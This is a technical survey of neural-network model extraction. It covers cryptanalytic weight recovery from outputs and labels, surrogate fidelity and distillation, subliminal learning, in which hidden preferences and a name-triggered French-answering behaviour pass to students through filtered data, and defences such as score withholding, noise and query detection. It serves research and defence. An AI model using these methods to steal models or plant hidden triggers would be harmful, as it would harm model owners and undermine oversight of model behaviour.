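### Recovering weights from labels alone

A copier who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can still find the decision boundary with line searches. In a ReLU network this boundary also consists of flat pieces, and it bends wherever a unit switches. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) was the first to use this structure, but its method still needed exponential time to recover the signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) then gave a polynomial-time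 method.

The copier follows the boundary until it reaches a bend caused by one of the model's units, then measures the direction each of the two pieces faces. If the model returned scores, the copier could subtract the gradients on the two sides to get the unit's weights. Labels reveal only the two directions, not how steeply the score changes along them, so the copier learns only that the weights are some combination of the two. A second bend caused by the same unit elsewhere gives another pair of directions. Usually only one set of weights, up to a constant factor, can be made from either pair.

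To find each unit's sign, the 2024 method walks along the boundary from each bend in two opposite directions and compares how far it gets before a unit in a later layer switches. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, write that this takes 100 to 1,000 bends per unit and is hard to do without access to the target's internals. Their own method needs no further queries. On the side of a bend where the unit is active, its weights help determine which way the boundary faces, so over many bends the boundary on that side faces more strongly towards or away from the unit's weight vector. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, their method found the right sign for 506 of 510 units, using 50 bends per unit. The 2024 method got 337 right from the same bends, although it had access to the internals.

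Ito and colleagues then extracted four trained networks, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, from labels alone. They believe this is the first such extraction from scratch. An updated version of the 2024 paper also reports one, but Ito and colleagues note that its target was an untrained, artificial network built in a way that makes the signs easy to find.

Even the smaller networks took about 5.3 billion queries each to extract, almost all of them to collect bends. At Amazon's 2016 price, that many queries would cost about $530,000 for a network with about 13,500 weights. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes a different step, sorting the bends by unit, several orders of magnitude faster, but this saves computing time rather than queries.

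The following table lists the main results. The figures for Jagielski and colleagues and for Rolnick and Körding come from a comparison by Carlini and colleagues. "Error" is the largest difference between the outputs of surrogate and target.

| Attack | Answers | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Raw output | 1 of 128 units | 100,480 | 1.2 million | Error up to 34 |
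| Carlini and colleagues | Raw output | 1 of 128 units | 100,480 | 3.0 million | Error up to 4 × 10^-8 |
| Rolnick and Körding | Raw output | 2 of 10 units | 210 | 4.2 million | Error up to 0.09 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Raw output | 2 of 10 units | 210 | 66,000 | Error up to 4 × 10^-12 |
| Rolnick and Körding | Raw output | 2 of 20 units | 420 | 34 million | Failed in ten attempts |
| Carlini and colleagues | Raw output | 2 of 20 units | 420 | 140,000 | Error up to 2 × 10^-12 |
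| Carlini and colleagues | Raw output | 40 and 20 units | 4,020 | 370,000 | Error up to 7 × 10^-13 |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Raw output | 8 of 256 units | 1.2 million | Not from scratch | Almost all signs |
| Liu and colleagues, digits | Raw output | 8 of 8 units | 6,700 | 300 million | Relative error up to 0.003% on 75% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Raw output | 8 of 8 units | 25,000 | 930 million | Relative error up to 0.04% on 74% of inputs |
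| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 4 of 16 units | 13,500 | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% (digits) and 100% (clothing) of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 of 16 units | 14,000 | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% (digits) and 99.7% (clothing) of inputs |

Depth clearly increases the number of queries needed. The CIFAR-10 network has a quarter as many weights as the largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted, but took about 300 times as many queries. The last two rows give fidelity on inputs drawn from a normal distribution, not on pictures of digits or clothes.

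### What no query can reveal

Exact extraction is impossible because different weights can give the same function. In the simplest case, swapping two hidden units, together with their weights in the next layer, does not change the output. A layer of 16 units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

Scale is just as arbitrary. In the example with two hidden units, 3 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) equals 0.3 · ReLU(10x₁ + 20x₂ − 20) for every input. Any positive factor, but no negative one, can move from one layer to the next this way, so the copier can ignore the scale but must find the signs.

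A dead unit returns zero for every input, so its weights could have any values. Whether a unit is dead depends on the inputs allowed. Even when Liu and colleagues searched inputs with pixel values from −1,000 to 1,000, only 57 of the 64 hidden units in their digit network ever switched. A unit that is always active can't be recovered on its own either, because it acts as a linear function and merges with the next layer. This does little harm if the attacker sees raw outputs. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), an earlier paper by Ito and his co-authors, argues that such units can make extraction take more than polynomial time when only labels are available, and proposes recovering them through switching points in the next layer.

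A copier who sees only labels can't recover the target's confidence, because doubling all the logits changes the probabilities but not the label.

There are probably further ambiguities. If two units have identical weights and biases, for instance, only the sum of their weights in the next layer affects the output. Carlini and colleagues extracted networks whose outputs matched the target's almost perfectly but whose weights they could not match to the target's by reordering and rescaling. For networks with sigmoid units, Liu and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by Fefferman that the complete output determines the architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes. In practice, a copier has only a finite number of rounded answers, not the complete output.

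None of these ambiguities matters to someone who only wants to use or attack the model, because all versions behave identically. A weight that affects the output but that the copier has failed to find does matter. Suppose unit A feeds into unit B and returns zero at every point where B switches. B's switching points then contain no information about the weight between A and B. If both units are active somewhere else, the copy lacks a weight that the target uses there. When Liu and colleagues tested one layer at a time, doubling the number of switching points left the same 8 such weights unrecovered. Ito and colleagues recover such weights through the next layer, as with units that are always active.

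The share of weights recovered is a poor measure of how well a copy behaves, because a few missing weights can affect many inputs. In their CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.90% of the weights that can affect the output, but only 73.47% of inputs were unaffected by the missing ones. In one layer of the digit network, a single missing weight affected 11% of inputs.

Agreement between outputs is an equally poor measure of how close the weights are. As *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) explains, a surrogate trained on the target's answers may agree with it on every input tested and still have unrelated weights. The paper also shows that deep layers remain hard to recover. Its experiments gave the copier access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and parameters, yet the final copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56.40% and 58.29%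 of predictions.

### How far deployed models are from the conditions

A model's parameters can be calculated when a service returns precise scores from a logistic regression or a decision tree, as BigML and Amazon did in 2016. Commercial neural networks are usually far from meeting these conditions.

Precision is probably the least obvious problem. The attacks that use raw outputs measure slopes by changing an input very slightly, so they assume 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. In the common 16-bit format, numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so changing an input by a millionth usually won't change the output. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this as one reason why the attacks do not apply to the 16-bit image networks it studies. The other reasons are that those networks are large and that some of their layers are wider than the ones before.

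The copier must also be able to send any list of numbers. A service that accepts ordinary image files allows 256 levels per colour, so the copier can't change a pixel value by a tiny step or set it to 1,000.

Most of the attacks assume that the copier knows the number of layers and the number of units in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops this assumption for fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It recovers the layer and unit counts along with the weights, by looking for traces that a wrong guess leaves in the calculation.

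In 2020, Carlini and colleagues considered only one condition essential to their attack, that the network use ReLU units or others made of straight pieces. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers PReLU units, which multiply negative values by a constant instead of setting them to zero. Its attack needs only the few highest probabilities, but the paper leaves the label-only case open. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) cites work on other units, including ELU, which is curved for negative inputs. The paper itself extracts a block of gated linear units, which multiply two signals together and are common in current language models. But the attack queries the block in isolation, which someone using a language model through an API can't do.

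The largest network in the table that anyone extracted from scratch has about 100,000 weights in a single hidden layer. Jagielski and colleagues used training to copy a pre-2020 image classifier with almost 2,000 times as many parameters, which had been trained on a billion Instagram photographs. For language models, a separate line of work calculates only the output layer, where the equations are linear again.

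## Why do surrogates trained on a target's outputs still disagree with it?

Researchers have calculated only small neural networks directly, without training a surrogate, so a copier still has to train one for most targets. Partly because of chance, a trained surrogate nearly always disagrees with the target on some inputs, even if the copier has the target's architecture, its training images and plenty of its answers.

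### Training the same network twice

Training a neural network is random in at least two ways. The software picks the initial weights at random and shuffles the training examples into small batches, each of which changes the weights a little. A number called a seed fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same seeds start from the same weights and process the same examples in the same order.

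Jagielski and colleagues used random seeds to measure how much chance affects agreement between a surrogate and its target. Their target classified Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with about 90% accuracy. The copier knew every detail of the training setup. They had the target label one data set and trained surrogates on it ten times for each combination of seeds. They then measured agreement on three kinds of input: ordinary test images, adversarial examples crafted on the target from those images, and uniform noise.

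| Seeds shared with the target | Test images | Adversarial examples | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Initial weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Batch order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Sharing only one seed between the surrogate and the target did not improve agreement. Sharing both seeds raised agreement by 6.5 percentage points on adversarial examples and 5.5 on noise, but by only 0.3 on test images. Even then, the two models labelled about one test image in 16 differently.

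Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the graphics processor, which can round the same calculation slightly differently from run to run. Different training labels may be another cause. The paper describes the figures both as agreement among the ten surrogates and as fidelity to the target. If the figures measure fidelity, the labels differed, because the target learned from the original labels and the surrogates from the target's answers.

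Low agreement on noise is expected, because training adjusts a network only where there is data, so two networks that fit the same pictures can behave differently elsewhere. Adversarial examples are closer to real pictures, but they lie near the target's decision boundary, where a slight shift in the surrogate's boundary changes the label. Even among test images, agreement was highest on the most typical examples of each class.

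Agreement of 93.4% on test images is fairly high. If the surrogates, like the target, were about 90% accurate, two models with unrelated errors would agree on little more than 81% of images. By the earlier two-classifier arithmetic, 93.4% agreement means that the models shared at least two-thirds of their errors. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that a copier with the target's exact training set could not exceed roughly this figure. The limit probably comes from that network and training method rather than from the data, since they report 95% or more on Fashion-MNIST in the same paper.

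### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Chance explains why two training runs produce different models, but not why training on the target's outputs fails to remove the differences. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) investigated this by distilling image classifiers. Each student (the surrogate) trained only on the probabilities from its teacher (the target), not on the true labels, so its only training objective was to match the teacher. In many of the experiments, both had the same architecture, so the student had enough capacity to match the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights.

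Stanton and colleagues found that distillation worked as expected on an easy task. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, with 84% to 86% accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's answers to 60,000 digits and several hundred thousand other handwritten characters agreed with it on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a larger student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture less than 80% of the time, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to its training data.

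One possible cause is too little data. One experiment tested this by altering the training images in many ways, using a teacher that combined five networks. Blending pairs of images worked best and gave 86% agreement, but ordinary cropping and flipping gave 84.5% at the same temperature. Much of that agreement was not due to copying, since students distilled from a completely different teacher often agreed with the original teacher almost as well.

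The images used for distillation might also come from the wrong distribution. A teacher has already fitted its own training images, so its answers on them could be unrepresentative. Stanton and colleagues tested this by splitting CIFAR-100 in half, training the teacher on one half and comparing students distilled on each. Students distilled on the half the teacher had not seen had higher fidelity but lower accuracy, and the best agreement in these experiments was only about 85%. Noise and unrelated images gave lower agreement than ordinary cropping and flipping.

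The main cause was optimisation. The students did not match the teacher even on the images they had trained on. Agreement on the training data was 95% with the synthetic images included and 60% with a mixture of rotations, flips and colour changes. Longer training helped only slightly. In a simpler network, this agreement rose from 78.95% after 300 passes to 83.3% after 5,000, and switching to another optimiser reduced it.

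To see whether gradient descent could find a good solution at all, Stanton and colleagues gave the student a head start. They mixed the teacher's final weights θ_t with random weights θ_r:

θ = λ · θ_t + (1 − λ) · θ_r

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a poor solution, but at 0.375 it jumped to nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Students that started from the teacher's *initial* weights did no better than students with random initial weights, agreeing with the teacher on 77.1% of test images compared with 77.2%. Sharing only the initial weights made no difference on Fashion-MNIST either.

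More varied queries determine the target's function more fully, but they also make it harder for the student to fit all the answers. Theoretical bounds on the number of queries don't account for this difficulty, because they assume that the student can find a function consistent with the labels. For deep networks, training may fail to find such a function even when the student has enough labels.

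Some students on CIFAR-100 were more accurate than teachers with the same architecture, despite poor fidelity. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds a similar pattern in language models on reasoning and instruction-following tasks, where distillation improved the students but their answers still differed considerably from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity to the teacher and performance was weak and not statistically significant. Free text rarely matches word for word, so the paper measures similarity by shared word sequences and closeness of meaning, which is a looser test than comparing labels.

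### Training for fidelity

If optimisation is the obstacle, a different training method might bring the surrogate closer without more queries. One option is to match how the target's output changes as well as the output itself. Jagielski and colleagues tried adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

α · |∇f(x) − ∇g(x)|²

Here ∇f(x) and ∇g(x) are the gradients of the target and surrogate with respect to the input, and α is the weight of the penalty. In preliminary experiments on Fashion-MNIST, adding the penalty raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%. Computing it requires the target's gradients, which an ordinary prediction service doesn't return.

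They had more success calculating some of the weights and training the rest. Their method for networks with one hidden layer occasionally miscalculates a first-layer weight. The error makes that unit's bias wrong too, which affects every input. In the worst case, this left a network of 128 hidden units with 80% fidelity. They kept the calculated first-layer weights, trained a correction to the biases along with the last layer, and reached 99.75%. Training works well here because few parameters are left to learn, but the copier must first be able to calculate a layer's weights.

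Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, try to extend this idea to larger image classifiers. They report that ActiveThief reaches only 94.25% fidelity even if the copier has the target's architecture, initial weights, training data and optimiser settings. Their method, MEBooster, uses part of the query budget to estimate weights in the target's lower layers, then initialises the surrogate with those estimates. It makes the surrogate wider than the target so that the surrogate can hold several estimates at once. After an ordinary extraction attack, it trains the surrogate further on all the queried inputs, so that those from early rounds count as much as later ones.

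Given the result at λ = 0.375, it makes sense to start near the target's final weights. MEBooster increased fidelity by up to 58.10%, but the surrogate in this best case must have been a poor copy to begin with. Its original fidelity was at most 41.9% if the gain is in percentage points, or 63.3% if it is relative. This result therefore doesn't show that MEBooster can remove the remaining disagreement when a surrogate already matches the target on 94% of inputs.

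### Outputs that carry more than the task

Surrogates can also pick up traits from a target that its answers don't appear to contain. In 2025, Alex Cloud and his colleagues reported this effect in language models and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer containing anything but numbers and separators. The student is a fresh copy of the same base model, without the instruction. After fine-tuning on the remaining answers, it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

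Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filter left related references in the data, according to Scientific American. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers can't identify the associated trait better than chance. This makes a readable clue unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a statistical one.

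The explanation from Cloud's team is a theorem about models with the same starting point. A simplified version, close to the derivation by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the initial weights of both models and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after a small amount of training. For some input x, let J be the table of derivatives showing how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

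Δ = η · Jᵀ J δ

To see whether this follows the teacher's own change δ, multiply the two:

δ · Δ = η · |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The square can't be negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. This holds for any input x, even one unrelated to what the teacher learned. If the teacher's change was itself a small gradient step on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step will also improve its performance on that task or leave it unchanged.

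Suppose a teacher and student start from the same two weights, the teacher's weights then change by (0.3, 0.4), and the output rises by 1 for each unit of either weight. The teacher's output is now 0.7 higher than the student's. With η = 0.1, the student changes its weights by (0.07, 0.07), and the dot product with the teacher's change is 0.049. If the student instead starts from different weights and its output is 2 above the teacher's, it changes its weights by (−0.2, −0.2), and the dot product is −0.14. This change corrects for the different starting point, which is unrelated to what the teacher learned.

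The effect also appears without language, in a test with handwritten digits. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that play no part in its training. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains only to match the extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) replicated the test, and its students recognised 55.28% of digits on average, with single runs ranging from 26.31% to 76.04%. Guessing would give 10%. Both sets of outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so training the student to match one set also changes the other.

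Papernot and colleagues found random noise useless for copying an image classifier, but Li and colleagues find that it works better than real pictures here. Probably an important part of the difference is the shared starting point, which Papernot and colleagues lacked, though they also had only labels.

The theorem gives the direction in which the student moves but little information about how far it will get. This helps explain why a shared starting point matters so much here but did nothing for fidelity in the work by Stanton and colleagues. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only near the shared start and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. In the digit replication, the steps that matched the extra outputs also tended to improve digit recognition, but the two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. A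 student with 55% accuracy is still a poor copy, although that is a surprising amount to learn from noise.

### Teachers and students with different starting points

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that in the original subliminal learning experiments, a preference for owls did not transfer between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must start from the same initialization. On its account, the link between a preference and a shift in the numbers the teacher generates is essentially arbitrary, so a student with different internals would learn something else from the same shift.

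Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more systematically on small open language models and found that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They fine-tuned students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, using many training settings, and trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did, and the typical increase in the animal's probability among those students.

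| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia models. The effect in every row is statistically distinguishable from chance, but it is far weaker without shared initial weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

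Some of this transfer seems to come from how often certain numbers appear. A preference for an animal can apparently change these frequencies, and another model might associate the numbers with the same animal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred as often as the first numbers in its answers. These still produced 40% to 92% of the same-model effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud's team had also found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano.

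When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But probabilities give the student more direct evidence, because even though the text contained no animals, the teacher still gave an animal's name a higher probability than usual as the next word. In a version of the method that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the effect. Tang and colleagues report this test in one direction between two Pythia models of different sizes, where almost none of the effect remained.

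Even with a shared starting point, the effect depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices determines how many parameters are trained. In Qwen, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. At rank 32, it fell to 12.9% when the student answered without the system prompt (the standing instruction) used in training. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

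*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues did find an effect when they combined full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, but they used a model with 160 million parameters and a much higher learning rate than usual. Model size and learning rate could both explain the disagreement, and these experiments don't separate them. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the strength of the effect varies with the preference, the model and how the teacher generates its numbers.

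Preferences are simple, and a short instruction can produce them in most models, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student could learn a new function. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network with 420 parameters that mapped four integers to four others. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday questions, and a filter removed all digits and any words related to the task. They trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens.

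The student learned part of the random network's function without seeing any examples of it. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. When the student trained only on text the teacher wrote, it explained none of the variation, although it did learn to answer with four numbers.

Training on text alone improved a skill that the student already had in a weaker form. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it was trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The teacher's accuracy was 95.2%. Another teacher had a hidden behaviour, answering in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on the teacher's probabilities over number sequences, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A copier who fine-tunes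 the same public base model as the target's owner could therefore acquire behaviour unrelated to any of the queries. This seems much less likely if the copier uses a different base model and sees only the target's text.

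## How do limits on the target's answers change what can be recovered?

A provider controls what its API returns, but not what a copier already has, such as unlabelled images or a pretrained network. The usual forms of answer have a strict order, because logits determine the probabilities, the probabilities determine the top-k scores, and those determine the label. A copier with logits can therefore do everything that a copier with labels can. Some services also return explanations meant to show why the model gave an answer. These don't fit neatly into the order because they contain a different kind of information, and some of them help a copier more than any list of scores.

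### What probabilities are worth

*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) proves how fast a surrogate can improve with three kinds of answer. The target has S possible inputs and A possible labels, and answers each query by drawing a label at random from its probabilities for that input. The surrogate's error is the share of probability it puts on the wrong labels, averaged over inputs. The last column of the table gives an example with 100 inputs, 10 labels and an error of 0.01, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

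| Each query returns | Error after n queries | Queries in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A label | √(SA/n) | 10 million |
| A label and its probability | SA/n | 100,000 |
| The probabilities of all labels | S/n | 10,000 |

When the target returns only labels, the copier has to estimate each probability by repeating the query and counting how often each label appears. The error of that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats. If the target returns all its probabilities, one query gives the exact values for that input, leaving errors only on inputs the copier hasn't queried.

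When the target returns a label and its probability, the extra information helps only if the copier uses it correctly. Zhao and Zhu prove that if the copier weights each example in the training loss by that probability, the surrogate converges to the squares of the target's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. If the target gives two labels 0.8 and 0.2, the surrogate would approach 0.94 and 0.06, and more queries would not correct the error.

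These rates are for a worst case in which nothing learned about one input helps with another, so they don't predict query counts for image classifiers. They also don't apply to a classifier that always returns its top label, because repeating a query to it reveals nothing about its probabilities.

### Gradients

Some explanations use the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input. A service might show this gradient as a saliency map, an image that highlights the most influential pixels. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w at every input, so a single query that returns the gradient recovers the model.

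In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) extend this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Like the attacks that use raw outputs, their method gets each unit's weights from the change in gradient at its crease, but the API returns each gradient in one query instead of about one per feature. For h hidden units, they prove that on the order of h · log h queries are enough for functional equivalence, regardless of the number of features d. With output values alone, the copier needs at least on the order of d · h queries, because there are about that many parameters and each answer is one number. For 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, that is roughly 460 queries with gradients and 78,400 with output values alone, ignoring constant factors.

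The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it does not cover networks with more hidden units than inputs, or the networks that are non-zero only in one tiny region and take billions of queries to copy.

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained surrogates to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. The queries were images from the same data set as the target's training data.

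| Target | Result | Ordinary queries | Gradient queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, digits | Target's own accuracy | About 1,000 | 1 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 95% accuracy | 1,000 | 10 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Reconstruction | 10,000 | 100 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 75% accuracy | About ten times as many as with gradients | Not stated as a count |

(Convolutional networks, which include VGG11 and ResNet-18, apply the same small filters all over an image.)

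The saving was smaller for more complex networks, and gradients helped very little in copying a VGG11 with a ResNet-18. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to produce cleaner maps, made practically no difference. Gradients also made random noise useful as a query. With gradients for 10 noise images, a surrogate of the convolutional digit network reached 84% accuracy, compared with 71% with ordinary answers for 10,000 noise images.

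Gradients are especially useful to a copier with no data, which otherwise needs many extra queries to estimate them when training its generator. *SoK* reports that the MEGEX attack, which takes gradients from explanations, matched DFME's 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million, and reached 91.61% with the full 20 million. Some processed forms of the gradient worked less well on CIFAR-10 than on simpler images.

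### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that an extra $10,000 of income would have been enough. The altered input lies at or very near the decision boundary. A copier who sees only labels would need a line search to find such a point.

The closest counterfactual also shows which way the boundary faces. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) prove in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. Suppose a lender approves applicants if 3x₁ + 4x₂ is at least 5. A rejected applicant at (0.3, 0.4) receives the counterfactual (0.6, 0.8). The difference is (0.3, 0.4), which is proportional to the hidden weights (3, 4), and the boundary passes through (0.6,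 0.8), where 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. If the copier knows that the boundary is straight, they can recover all of it from this one query. With 100 features, one query would still be enough, compared with about 990 yes/no answers in the earlier calculation for an error of 0.001.

If the boundary is curved, each counterfactual gives only a flat surface that touches it at one point. The copier can build a surrogate that accepts an input if it lies on the accepted side of all these surfaces. For n counterfactuals and d features, Dissanayake and Dutta show that the expected share of inputs on which surrogate and target disagree shrinks at least as fast as

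n^(−2/(d−1))

once n is large. With 3 features, doubling the number of counterfactuals halves this bound. With 11 features it takes 32 times as many, and with 21 it takes 1,024 times as many. The guarantee is therefore weak for models with many features, although a nearly flat boundary can be much easier to copy than the bound suggests.

The theorem assumes that the accepted region is convex (without dents or holes) and has a smooth boundary, that the service returns the closest counterfactual, and that fidelity is measured on uniformly drawn inputs. Under these conditions, the surrogate's only possible error is to accept inputs that the target rejects.

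Real services often return counterfactuals that are close but not the closest, and only to people who were refused. If a copier adds them to the training data as ordinary accepted examples, the surrogate's boundary shifts into the rejected region, because training tends to keep the boundary away from the examples and these lie right on it. Dissanayake and Dutta instead train the surrogate to give counterfactuals a probability of about 0.5. This produced higher fidelity than the ordinary method on four data sets about income, credit and reoffending.

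*SoK* describes an attack that can recover an exact copy of a decision tree from counterfactuals alone. In many settings, it uses orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues.

Other explanations score how important each feature was for a decision. A copier can use the scores to decide which features to vary in the next query, or train the surrogate to reproduce them alongside the predictions. According to *SoK*, training the surrogate on the scores added 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. Scores for single pixels gave too little information to guide queries on images. Turning explanations off doesn't remove the whole advantage, because a copier can approximate some of them from the target's predictions.

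### Withholding or rounding scores

The simplest defence is to return only the predicted label, without class probabilities. Linear models then take many more queries to copy, but Juuti and colleagues found only a small effect on deep networks that classified digits and traffic signs. Surrogates trained on full probabilities agreed with the target only 0 to 3 percentage points more often than those trained on labels. Withholding probabilities did more to hinder adversarial attacks. With 50 images per class, 65% of adversarial examples crafted on the digit surrogate fooled the target if it had returned probabilities, compared with 48% if it had returned labels.

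*Distilling Double Descent* (2021) offers a possible explanation for why a student can learn so well from labels. A large teacher network may give nearly all its probability to one class, so its scores are already close to plain labels. Such answers can still train a good student if, roughly speaking, they preserve which class is truly the most probable. In that case, withholding the scores hinders the copier little, while honest customers lose a measure of how far to trust each prediction.

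Rounding is a milder limit. It rules out the attacks on neural networks that measure tiny changes in the output, but it is weak protection for a simple model. For example, the logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5 took three queries to solve. If the service rounds the three probabilities to one decimal place, they become 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the copier calculates weights of about (1.79, −0.81) and a bias of 0.41. These numbers are clearly wrong, but the decision boundary has turned by only about 2 degrees, so the surrogate would still give the same label on most inputs. Rounding to two decimal places causes a smaller error. It is still possible to recover the weights of a small neural network when the service returns only labels, though this has taken billions of queries.

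### Adding noise

A provider can also return some wrong answers on purpose, which harms honest customers as well as copiers. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) compares the two effects by measuring how often customers get the target's real answer and how often the copier's surrogate agrees with the target.

Adding noise carelessly can hurt customers more than the copier. In one simulation, the defence distorted the scores of a linear classifier symmetrically on both sides of its boundary. Customers got the right label 86% of the time, but a surrogate trained on the distorted answers agreed with the real model on 92% of inputs, because most of the errors cancelled out in training. In a second simulation, with a gentler distortion and queries mostly from one side of the boundary, customers got the right label 98% of the time and the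 surrogate agreed with the real model on 90% of inputs.

Xian and colleagues also analyse a defence that answers at random in a chosen region and truthfully elsewhere. Suppose 10% of queries fall in that region. Half the random answers there will be wrong, so customers get a wrong label 5% of the time. Suppose also that a second plausible model gives the opposite label everywhere in the region and the same label everywhere else. Both models fit the answers equally well, so the copier can only guess between them. A right guess gives a perfect copy and a wrong one gives 90% fidelity, for an average of 95%. On average, the copier thus loses exactly as much accuracy as the customers do, which makes the defence unattractive to the provider.

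One published defence of this kind flips labels near the decision boundary with probability just under one half. In tests with 1,000 queries, customers received the right label about 90% of the time and the copier reached about 62% fidelity. Xian and colleagues attribute the low fidelity to the copier having too little data at that stage, so the result may not mean that this defence offers a better trade-off. The theorem also doesn't cover every use of the defence. For example, if the boundary is a straight line with a noisy strip along it, no other straight line gives the opposite answer throughout the strip and the same answer outside it.

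### Detecting unusual queries

A provider can leave its answers unchanged and look for clients whose queries don't resemble normal use. PRADA, a detector proposed by Juuti and colleagues, measures the distance from each new query to that client's nearest earlier query with the same predicted label. For natural inputs, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. Extraction attacks often create inputs by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, so the distances cluster at certain values. After 100 queries, PRADA starts calculating the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for normally distributed data, and raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

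| Target and threshold | Line-search attack | Jacobian-based attack | Random-direction attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 5,560 queries | 120 | 130 | None |
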